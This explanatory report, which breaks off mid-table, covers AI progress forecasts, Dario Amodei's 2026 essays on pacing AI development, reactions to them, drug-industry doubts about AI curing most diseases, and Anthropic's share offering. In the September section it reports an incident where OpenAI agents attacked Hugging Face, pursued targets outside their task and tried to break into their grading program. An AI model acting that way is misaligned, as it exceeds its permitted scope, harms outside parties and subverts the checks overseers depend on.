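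This reply still requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Without one, every imaginable catastrophe deserves attention if it is large enough, and there is no way to choose between them. Nordmann's complaint about scarce attention is then reasonable, because officials and researchers who spend time on one danger have less time for others.

The reply also works much better for some measures than for others. A government that trains its officials to use AI well gains something even if progress is slow. But a policy that does $50 million of damage if the forecast is wrong would be a bad response to the 2 percent risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to drastic measures for controlling superintelligence, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to build resilience, the ability to adapt to AI's effects as they appear.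 In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience is useful against gradual and widespread harms as well as catastrophes.

Several of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals, such as building AI tools that help people make decisions together, would be sensible even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that a century of progress in less than a decade is likely, not just possible, and the value of these precautions is not evidence for that forecast.

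Better information would be useful whichever forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy, and Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish. The most important figures are how quickly the companies' algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

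## Amodei's essays of 2026: the same forecast as a reason to slow down

In January 2026, fifteen months after "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei asked what a government should fear from the powerful AI he had described in that essay. He returned to the question in June and September. His estimate of when such AI would arrive hardly changed, but what he proposed doing about it did. In January he wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, in June he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and by September he wanted the industry to slow down.

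### January: a country of fifty million geniuses

In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei estimates that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, and that by then AI might be building its own successors without help. He asks readers to imagine advising a major state on national security in about 2027, when a country of 50 million people appears, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. They also think faster: "for every cognitive action we can take, this country can take ten."

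The factor of ten here applies to thoughts, whereas the tenfold rate in the 2024 essay applied to discoveries. It is also a rough figure, since Amodei writes in the same sentence that AI can work hundreds of times faster than people.

Amodei's imagined adviser has five worries. The new country might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use it to kill on a large scale. A dictator or company that controlled it might seize power. Even if it traded peacefully, it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth. Finally, the flood of new technology might destabilise societies in unforeseen ways, which is the worry closest to MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges.

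Amodei is concerned that AI systems already behave in strange ways that their makers did not intend. He expects some of that behaviour to be persistent and destructive, and to matter more as the systems become more capable. He does not think that AI will inevitably turn on people. He rejects the argument that training AI to pursue goals must teach it to seek power, because it relies on a loose theory about incentives as if that were proof.

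In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The remedies were fairly modest. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they were that companies should train models on a written set of values, monitor them constantly and publish any problems, while governments should start with laws that require openness about safety. Amodei thought stricter rules might backfire or destroy economic value. He expected they might become necessary, but only with stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

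### June: a tree that takes a day to say hello

By June, Amodei thought he had the evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If the trend continued for "only a year or two longer", powerful AI would probably follow, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

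Amodei had also said one to two years in January, so the expected date had moved back by about as much time as had passed. But in January he gave powerful AI only "a decent chance" of arriving that soon, and now he called it likely if the trend held.

Amodei's main evidence of danger was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He said it had shown that AI could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought biological weapons might be next, and that AI acting against its makers' wishes might soon follow. He had not wanted binding rules in 2023 and 2024, because legislators would have had to guess what form the dangers would take. Now he wanted the government to treat large AI models somewhat like aircraft. Independent testers would check them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive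 sooner. The government could block a model that failed.

Amodei wants regulators to move faster on the technologies that AI helps to invent. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval process. If research ran at ten times its normal speed, laboratories would make 70 to 80 years' worth of discoveries in the time it took to approve one drug. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some tests, such as toxicity studies in several animal species.

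Amodei treats medicines and powerful AI differently because regulators have long experience with medicines and almost none with powerful AI. The distinction is hardest to maintain in biology, which he considers both the likely source of AI's greatest benefits and one of the four dangers.

### September: "an extra year or two"

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. It gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next ones. The second is an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

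Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when open letters first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are far more informative, and that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants time to test models, study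 how they work internally and improve how the companies are run.

Amodei proposes three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, and to verify them.

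The phrase "pacing the frontier" came from an earlier open letter. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Amodei went further, though he does not want companies to stop training models.

Amodei begins even this essay with the promise that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". In 2024 he had counted those years from the arrival of powerful AI, but here he omits that condition. If powerful AI was still one or two years away, as he had estimated in June, the cures would take 6 to 12 years, or 7 to 14 with the extra year or two he was asking for.

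### What a delay buys, and what it costs

If progress runs at ten times its baseline rate, institutions have one calendar year to deal with each decade's worth of change. Starting the acceleration two years later gives them two more years to prepare, but once it begins, they still have only one year per decade of change. Halving the rate to fivefold gives them two years per decade of change. Delaying or slowing the acceleration also makes patients wait longer for treatments.

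Amodei has a personal reason to care about that wait. His father, Riccardo, died of a rare illness in 2006. Within four years of his death, according to a 2025 profile in the newsletter Big Technology, a breakthrough changed the illness from 50 percent fatal to 95 percent curable. Amodei left theoretical physics for biology after his father died. He told the newsletter that he got "really angry" when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down, because his father had died for lack of a cure that could have come a few years earlier.

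The table compares the choices for a cure four baseline years away (his father's was at most that far) and for one 50 baseline years away. It assumes that research continues at its normal pace until the acceleration begins.

| Course | Calendar time per ten baseline years of change | Cure 4 baseline years away | Cure 50 baseline years away | A full century of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, starting now | 1 year | 5 months | 5 years | 10 years |
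| Tenfold, starting in two years | 1 year once it starts | 2.2 years | 6.8 years | 11.8 years |
| Fivefold, starting now | 2 years | 10 months | 10 years | 20 years |

A cure less than 18 baseline years away would reach patients sooner with a slower rate than with a later start. At 18 baseline years, the cure would take 3.6 years either way, and beyond that the later start would be faster. For an illness like Riccardo Amodei's, each year of waiting would mean about 45 more deaths for every hundred patients, because the new treatment cut deaths from 50 in a hundred to about five.

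Slowing down could still be right despite these deaths, because a catastrophe could kill far more people and prevent the cures as well. If a delay led to a million deaths and a catastrophe would kill a billion people, the delay would save lives on average as long as it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Amodei says that a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

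Whether a later start or slower progress is better also depends on what people need the time for. Alignment is largely a problem to solve before AI becomes powerful, so a later start helps. MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges would keep arriving throughout the acceleration, so slower progress would help more with those. Faster institutions would also help with these challenges, and no patient would have to wait longer. If regulators and legislators learned to work twice as fast, they could handle tenfold progress as well as they would otherwise handle fivefold. Much of Amodei's June essay is about making institutions faster.

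His September proposal mainly concerns when powerful AI arrives. Slower improvement in AI models would delay it, but would not by itself slow science afterwards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed.

Delaying the danger by a year or two would take a drastic slowdown if it is as close as Amodei fears. If a group of agents able to take over the internet would otherwise arrive in 12 months, companies would have to cut progress to half its expected pace to delay it by one year, or to a third to delay it by two. If it would otherwise arrive in six months, they would have to cut the pace to a third for a one-year delay, or a fifth for two.

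### How much time the proposed rules would add

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he now outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models.

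The next day, Lifland (2026), a researcher at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are the middle values of wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

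Anthropic had committed to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the acceleration would gain about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Delaying a pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) by six weeks would gain only two or three days if other research continued, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. All these gains are much shorter than a year or two, although Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

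Lifland wants much more, because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this would outlast the American lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate that agreement, and resume research, slowly, only if China refuses.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to progress and what they expect it to be able to do. Lifland and Amodei are a partial exception, because both expect very fast progress and differ mostly about how long it will take to learn to build such AI safely.

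### Rivals agree and governments refuse

The heads of competing companies supported the September essay within days. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Altman's promise committed OpenAI to the first of the three steps, but agreeing with the essay did not commit anyone to a particular speed.

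President Trump rejected the idea, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Babel's *Трамп назвав обманом побоювання щодо розвитку ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says that he considered a strong and intelligent president the only safeguard AI needed, and that he said his administration already had enormous legal powers over AI companies.

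China's response was also hostile. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for this reading, because he wants to slow AI down while keeping advanced chips from China so that it cannot catch up.

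The New Indian Express column examines this tension using a two-player race model from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The column says that Amodei is trying to prevent this by restricting China's access to chips. But in the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and a shortage of chips doesn't change how it sees a catastrophe. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" also makes agreement harder, because in the model the room for agreement shrinks as the prize for winning grows.

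A speed limit would also be hard to verify. Amodei cites the SALT arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model, but those agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. According to the column, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering ordinary questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only in companies that let them in.

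### Whether the warnings serve the company

Critics had been saying that Amodei's warnings helped his business. Quartz called the January essay "a positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment. In 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei told Big Technology that this was "the most outrageous lie" he had ever heard. Huang also had a commercial interest, since Amodei was asking the government to restrict sales of Nvidia's chips to China.

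The September essay gave critics a stronger case, because Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and about to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the leading company should help set the pace of development. His newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also disputes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who have influence because the government can impose serious penalties.

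Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation well above $1.5 trillion, according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026). That month Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, accused the company of regulatory capture, that is, of using fear to obtain government rules that would hurt its competitors, especially those whose models anyone can download and run.

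Amodei's proposals partly fit the charge. The only step Anthropic took alone in September was to admit evaluators, which need not slow it down much. A common speed limit would also hold back the companies trying to overtake it. But someone who sincerely feared a race would make the same proposals, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Better evidence of sincerity would be steps that require Anthropic to give something up whatever its rivals do. The 14-day wait is one, though by Lifland's figures the sacrifice is small.

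Other critics say Amodei is too gloomy. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings had fed an American backlash against data centres, and urged him to be a more positive advocate for his industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* reports Amodei's reply that his message had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". He blamed the backlash on a "crisis of trust", in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding new ways to cheat them. He also rejected the idea that regulation always concentrates power. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, answered that wealthy industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

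Amodei's major essays up to then support his claim of balance. The 2024 essay was hopeful, the January one was about dangers, and the June one dealt with both. But Baker was talking about the effect on the public, and a warning such as Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs may have reached many people who never read the essays. Mowshowitz, who worries more about AI than Baker does, has the opposite complaint. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, which Amodei asserts more than he argues for.

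In his reply to Baker, Amodei said that people should instead criticise AI companies because they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He wrote that telling people AI would cure cancer had become a cliché that most of them thought deceptive, and that what would work was actually curing it. Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, agreed on this point, saying that people often assume that smarter models will lead directly to cures and overlook how much of the necessary infrastructure is still missing.

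## The promise to cure most diseases and the reply from medicine

In 2025 and 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies said that AI might cure all or most diseases within about ten years. Many of the drug company executives and biologists who replied already use AI and expect a lot from it. They doubt the forecast mainly because they think a shortage of intelligence is only part of why medical progress is slow.

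### What Hassabis and Amodei predicted

In April 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that curing all disease with the help of AI was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so. I don't see why not". He set no condition about what AI would first have to achieve. Dattani and Trefethen, hosts of the Works in Progress podcast *Hard Drugs*, quote the whole remark, which begins with "I think one day maybe". The Spanish version in Xataka's *Los consejeros delegados de las farmacéuticas no se creen que la IA* omits those words, so Hassabis appears to say flatly that people can cure all diseases.

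At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Amodei had said it was "not at all crazy" to guess that biologists might double the human lifespan in a century, and that AI could deliver that century of progress in five or ten years "if we really get this A.I. stuff right". Observer (2025) wrote that this could happen as soon as 2030, counting five years from the speech. But Amodei also guessed in Davos that AI would surpass all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Counting five to ten years from then gives 2031 to 2037.

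In August 2026, Amodei repeated his 2024 forecast on X. On 23 September, he wrote about curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years when he announced that Claude had identified a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. According to Jiemian News' *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), he said this might be possible if AI could be applied at every stage of biomedical research and development. The headline of Mion (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, omits this condition.

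| Date | Speaker | Prediction | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei, in Davos | A century of biology in five or ten years, perhaps including a doubled lifespan | People get AI right |
| April 2025 | Hassabis | A cure for all disease, maybe within a decade or so | None |
| August 2026 | Amodei, on X | 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 | None reported |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, in "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | None |
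| 23 September 2026 | Amodei, on X | Cures for most diseases in 5 to 10 years may be possible | AI is applied at every stage of research and development |

In November, Amodei told prospective investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past in, "I think, less than a decade". *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) transcribes the remark. Several of the replies below followed it.

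"Most diseases" could mean most of the diseases listed in a medical textbook or most of the illness that people suffer. A few common conditions cause much of the suffering, and they are among the hardest to cure. The AI newsletter Transformer points out that sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis each have a single molecular cause, while cancer is a name for more than 200 diseases that affect different cells and organs. Researchers could cure many single-gene disorders without changing what most old people die of.

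### Missing data and knowledge

Dave Ricks, head of the drug maker Eli Lilly, answered the investor video on X. He thought the prospect "would be amazing" but was "not likely". Kalinic quotes his reason in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*: "The map of biology is still largely a blank page".

Vas Narasimhan, head of Novartis, made a similar objection even though he sits on Anthropic's board. He told the *Financial Times*, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, that people understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the human body. They understand far more of how code and language work, he said, so AI can learn to predict those much better. The computational chemist Rich Law estimated that data exist for under 1 percent of biology. Both figures are impressions, since nobody knows how much there is to find out.

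DeepMind's AlphaFold, the most successful use of AI in biology so far, shows more exactly what cancer research lacks. In July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions of the shape of every protein in the human body. Laboratory researchers had taken about 50 years to work out half as many. As Transformer explains, AlphaFold could learn from a huge, clean public database of known structures. Its makers also knew exactly what kind of answer they needed, and scientists already had ways to check it. Cancer researchers have no equivalent database, and the answer they need might be anything from a small molecule to a treatment made of living cells. Some of the data are very hard to collect. A biopsy captures a tumour at one moment, and measuring the contents of a cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same cells become resistant to a drug.

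Even simple organisms are hard to predict. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, that biologists who put a plant gene into the bacterium *E. coli* cannot tell in advance whether the cell will make a working protein from it. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died as newborns, while the rest seemed entirely normal, because other proteins can sometimes take over a missing protein's work. The effects of a drug that blocks one protein can be just as hard to predict.

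McCarty is sympathetic to Amodei's forecast and suggests ways to speed up the laboratory work it depends on. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, partly because *E. coli* needs about 20 minutes to divide. Using a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in under ten minutes might save a day or two. Cheaper DNA would let more people run more experiments, but its price, which fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, has not fallen since 2020. Automation may also be harder than it sounds. One laboratory in London took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment, and a robot would have had to detect the oily film on the dish to find the cause.

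A supporter of the forecast could answer that better AI will need less data because it will choose experiments more cleverly and find patterns in old results. This is plausible for questions that many laboratories can study at once. But Transformer argues that AI cannot simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body, and that much old data is in notebooks and obsolete file formats, with important details missing. According to The Indian Express, even OpenAI adviser Fidji Simo, who believes AI can cure all diseases, considers data and infrastructure a bigger obstacle than regulation.

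But researchers can sometimes find a cure without understanding the biology. Dattani describes how Edward Jenner made a smallpox vaccine from cowpox in 1796, long before anyone knew what a virus was. She says researchers still find drugs for diseases they do not understand, including a schizophrenia drug approved in 2024. This weakens the argument that people must fill in most of Ricks's blank page first. But researchers who do not know why a drug should work have to rely even more on testing it in animals and people, which is the slowest part of the process.

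### What AI has done for drug companies

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, based his objection on his company's experience. Newspapers widely quoted him as calling such predictions "complete BS". According to Mint, he was talking about an unnamed technology leader who had told him that AI would cure 90 percent of human disease in seven years, not about Amodei.

Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* reports that AI companies searched Vertex's existing data on 10,000 compounds and that none of them produced a working drug. Kalinic's account is less clear. It says Vertex tested about 50 AI companies on about 10,000 compounds, which could suggest a trial of 10,000 new drugs. "It just doesn't work by itself", Leiden says in Johnson's *Drug CEOs Balk at AI Hype on New Drugs*. *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;*, from the Greek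 business site newmoney, reports that he does find AI useful as a "copilot" for scientists.

This is good evidence against companies that claim their software can invent a drug without help. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do now, because none of these accounts gives dates for the searches, and some of the tools may be several years old. The accounts also omit what counted as a working drug and how many Vertex's own chemists would have found in the same data. Amodei forecasts what a virtual biologist could do if it chose its own experiments, which is a different task from searching one company's records.

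Other drug makers report real gains from AI in the early stages of their work. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) collects several of them:

- Novo Nordisk has cut the rounds of designing, making and testing a new molecule from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four.
- Sanofi says it saved at least a year on an asthma drug, lunsekimig, because an AI-enabled approach let it skip a study for choosing the dose.
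- Bristol Myers Squibb says that one of its candidates for sickle cell anaemia would not exist without its AI systems.

If Novo Nordisk's rounds run one after another, the work now takes 12 weeks instead of 64, which is more than five times as fast. These are the companies' own figures, and no outsider has checked them.

Drug makers also have reasons to play down what AI companies can do. The Business Times' *AI’s billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans* reports that executives at a life science conference in November worried that AI companies could become their competitors and were attracting investors with flashy promises. But drug makers want investors to think well of their own use of AI too, so they have little reason to deny that it helps.

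### The effect of faster discovery on a 12-year path

Narasimhan says a new drug takes 12 years to develop on average. The early work, before trials in people, takes four of those years, and AI can already save up to two of them. Human trials and regulatory review take the other eight years or so. If AI made the early work ten times as fast, it would take about five months, and the whole process would take 8.4 years instead of 12, making it only 1.4 times as fast.

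| Change | Before human trials | Trials and review | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| AI saves two early years | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1.2 |
| Early work goes ten times as fast | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 |
| Early work takes no time | 0 years | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Early work goes ten times as fast, and trials and review take one year | 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 8.6 |

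Novo Nordisk's fivefold gain saves one year out of 12, so it speeds up the whole path by about 9 percent. The benefit would be smaller if human testing takes longer than Narasimhan's figures imply. Kalinic cites an X user's count, which found that the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years from the first human test to approval. If early work takes four years and trials and review take 14, making the early work ten times faster would make the whole path only 1.25 times faster.

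If a drug takes 8.4 years from the first idea to approval, most of the cures forecast for the next ten years would have to come from drugs that are already in development or that researchers start on in the next year and a half.

Amodei's argument relies on the number of possible treatments as well as on speed. According to Semana's *Dario Amodei dio anuncio que sorprende al mundo* (2026), he said in September that faster early discovery could move more possible treatments into the later stages. This part of the argument is correct. Once a pipeline is full, the number of new drugs each year depends on how many candidates enter trials and what share of them succeed, not on how long each one takes.

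Narasimhan hopes that within a decade AI will raise the share of drug candidates that succeed from 8 percent to 12, and cut the whole development process from 12 years to eight. The higher success rate would produce 50 percent more drugs from the same number of trials. Even with that success rate, companies that wanted to produce ten times as many drugs as they do now would have to test almost seven times as many candidates, and find the patients, doctors and money to do it. Trefethen cites "Eroom's law", the tendency of drug development to get harder and more expensive while computing gets cheaper. The name is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

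### Whether better drugs make trials shorter

The last row of the table comes close to Amodei's tenfold rate, so his forecast depends heavily on shorter trials. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that trials would get much faster as AI designed better drugs, and might take a year. That suggestion follows from his 2024 argument that highly effective drugs need smaller trials.

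Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 10 percent of drugs that enter trials now succeed. Better design could raise that figure, but doctors would still have to recruit and follow patients, side effects would take time to appear, and regulators would have to be satisfied.

The distinction is sound for a single trial, but the chance of success does affect how long patients wait for a cure. Researchers need ten attempts on average to find a drug that works if each has a 10 percent chance of success, and two if each has a 50 percent chance. If the attempts ran one after another and each took eight years, the average wait would fall from 80 years to 16 without any trial getting shorter. The real difference would be smaller, because companies test many drugs at once and abandon some of the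 failures early.

Hepatitis C is a good test of Amodei's answer. According to Business Today, he said in August that it killed his father and that sofosbuvir and similar drugs now cure around 95 percent of patients. Chronic hepatitis C seldom clears up without treatment, so if a drug cured 19 of the first 20 patients, doctors would hardly need a huge trial to know that it worked. A blood test shows within months whether the virus has gone. For a disease like this, making a drug more effective does make it quicker and cheaper to prove that it works.

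However well a drug works, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Alex Devereson, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, attributes around a quarter of failures in mid- and late-stage trials to unintended effects in the body, which current AI models struggle to predict. Designing a molecule that hits its target better does not prevent those failures.

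The COVID-19 vaccines took less than the year Amodei suggests, which supports his point about speed but not his explanation of it. A vaccine trial has to wait for unvaccinated people to fall ill. If 1 percent of them do so during the study, a comparison group of 10,000 produces only 100 cases, and even a perfect vaccine would still need a group that large. The COVID-19 trials finished quickly because companies recruited tens of thousands of volunteers for each one and the virus was spreading fast. An equally good vaccine against a rarer infection could take years to test.

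Both successes were also against a single virus. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out in Transformer that researchers who want to know whether a cancer patient stays in remission for five years have to wait five years. Trials can be shorter when untreated patients get worse quickly. If half of them die within six months, a trial of a drug that saves nearly everyone will show that it works within a year. But when a disease develops slowly, even a perfect drug looks no better than a placebo until the patients without it begin to decline. Alzheimer's develops over decades, so a prevention trial would be among the hardest to shorten.

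Trials can avoid the wait for the eventual outcome by measuring an early sign of the disease instead, such as a substance in the blood. Teslo and Amodei both want more of these measures, but Amodei also wants trials to require less evidence, while Teslo wants more and faster early-stage trials. AI could help find reliable early signs, but it would need data from human trials, which for now have to run at their present speed.

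Narasimhan thinks trials could become much smaller if regulators were convinced that AI could predict how a drug would behave in the body. He still expects to need tests in animals and then people for the foreseeable future. And good predictions might not be enough to get a drug tested. Asimov Press gives the example of osteoporosis, for which researchers have strong laboratory models but the cost of large trials still discourages companies from investing.

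### Living to 150

Doubling the human lifespan would take more than curing diseases one at a time. In adults, the yearly risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of age. A treatment that halved the risk at every age would therefore add only about eight years to life. To add 75 years this way, medicine would have to cut the risk about 660-fold. The alternative is to slow ageing, so that the risk takes longer to double.

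Researchers would also struggle to show that such a treatment worked. Someone who first takes it at 60 in 2030 would turn 150 in 2120. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, says that even trials measuring the lifespan of primates cannot practically be scaled up. Unless researchers find the measure of ageing that Amodei hopes for, nobody could confirm a doubling of lifespan for most of a century, so it would be hard to count as an achievement of the next ten years.

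### Getting a cure to patients

A disease can persist even after a drug for it is approved. According to Trefethen, many scientists and drug developers think discovery is not the main obstacle. They worry more about side effects, the cost of trials, the difficulty of manufacturing new kinds of treatment, and health systems that fail to get drugs to the people who need them.

Hepatitis C has a cure that works for nearly everyone who takes it, yet millions of people still have the disease, many of them without knowing it. They need testing and affordable treatment rather than a better drug. A forecast that researchers will discover a cure for a disease within ten years could therefore come true while that disease remained common. Amodei treated discovery and delivery separately in his 2024 essay, but not in his later statements about curing most diseases.

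### Researchers who are more hopeful

Some people who work in biomedicine accept much of the promise. Eric Kelsic, head of the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer, but it will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease, cancer included. Ken Macnamara runs Trogenix, a Scottish company founded in 2023 that uses AI to target cancer cells and has already begun an early trial in patients with brain tumours. He says the company could not have brought the treatment to patients five years ago.

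Despite its doubts, Transformer expects AI to make some trials faster and cheaper in the long run. It calls AI "game-changing where data already exists" but premature elsewhere. Narasimhan thinks the effect will probably fall between the two industries' expectations.

None of them endorses the ten-year deadline. They agree with Amodei that AI will matter greatly to medicine, and Kelsic agrees that people will eventually cure everything, but that leaves open whether it will take ten years or fifty. The best-qualified supporters of the short timescale are Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and Amodei, who has a doctorate in biophysics. Both run companies that would profit if others believed them.

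Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She wrote that she would wait a little longer for a cure if this let people approach AI more carefully, even if waiting meant losing her fertility.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

As of November 2026, American regulators had not approved any drug designed by AI. Ya Libnan reports a March count of 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical testing, from 69 companies. Eight months earlier, there were about 117 candidates. Most were still at an early stage in March. Waqas Haque, a cancer specialist at the University of Chicago who helped compile the count, expects a sharp increase in both laboratory work and trials over the next one to three years.

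The label "AI-enabled" can cover both a drug that software designed from scratch and one for which AI only helped to choose a target or a dose, so the number of drugs that AI designed may be much smaller. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, was still working towards its first trial. Hassabis had said it would have a drug in human testing by the end of 2026.

If the 129 candidates fail as often as other drugs, about 10 to 13 of them will reach patients. At the 12 percent success rate Narasimhan hopes for, about 15 would. Even if all 129 succeeded, there would be fewer of them than kinds of cancer. A candidate that entered its first human trial in 2026 and took the average eight years would reach patients in about 2034, near the end of the decade Hassabis spoke of.

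## Anthropic's 2026 share offering: what investors were told

Dario Amodei's remark that major diseases would be relics of the past in under a decade came from a sales presentation. Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Between August and the first day of trading, Amodei and the company made the same medical promise to the general public, in a legal filing, and to investors, with different wording each time.

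A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business, its finances and its risks. The company then presents itself to investors in a roadshow. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and it released its roadshow video on 10 November. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, companies must publish the filing at least 15 days before a roadshow, so Anthropic started its roadshow on the first day it could.

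### Four wordings of one promise

The table compares four statements. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* quotes the first two, Financial Express the third, and Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* the fourth.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Claim | Time allowed | Condition or hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
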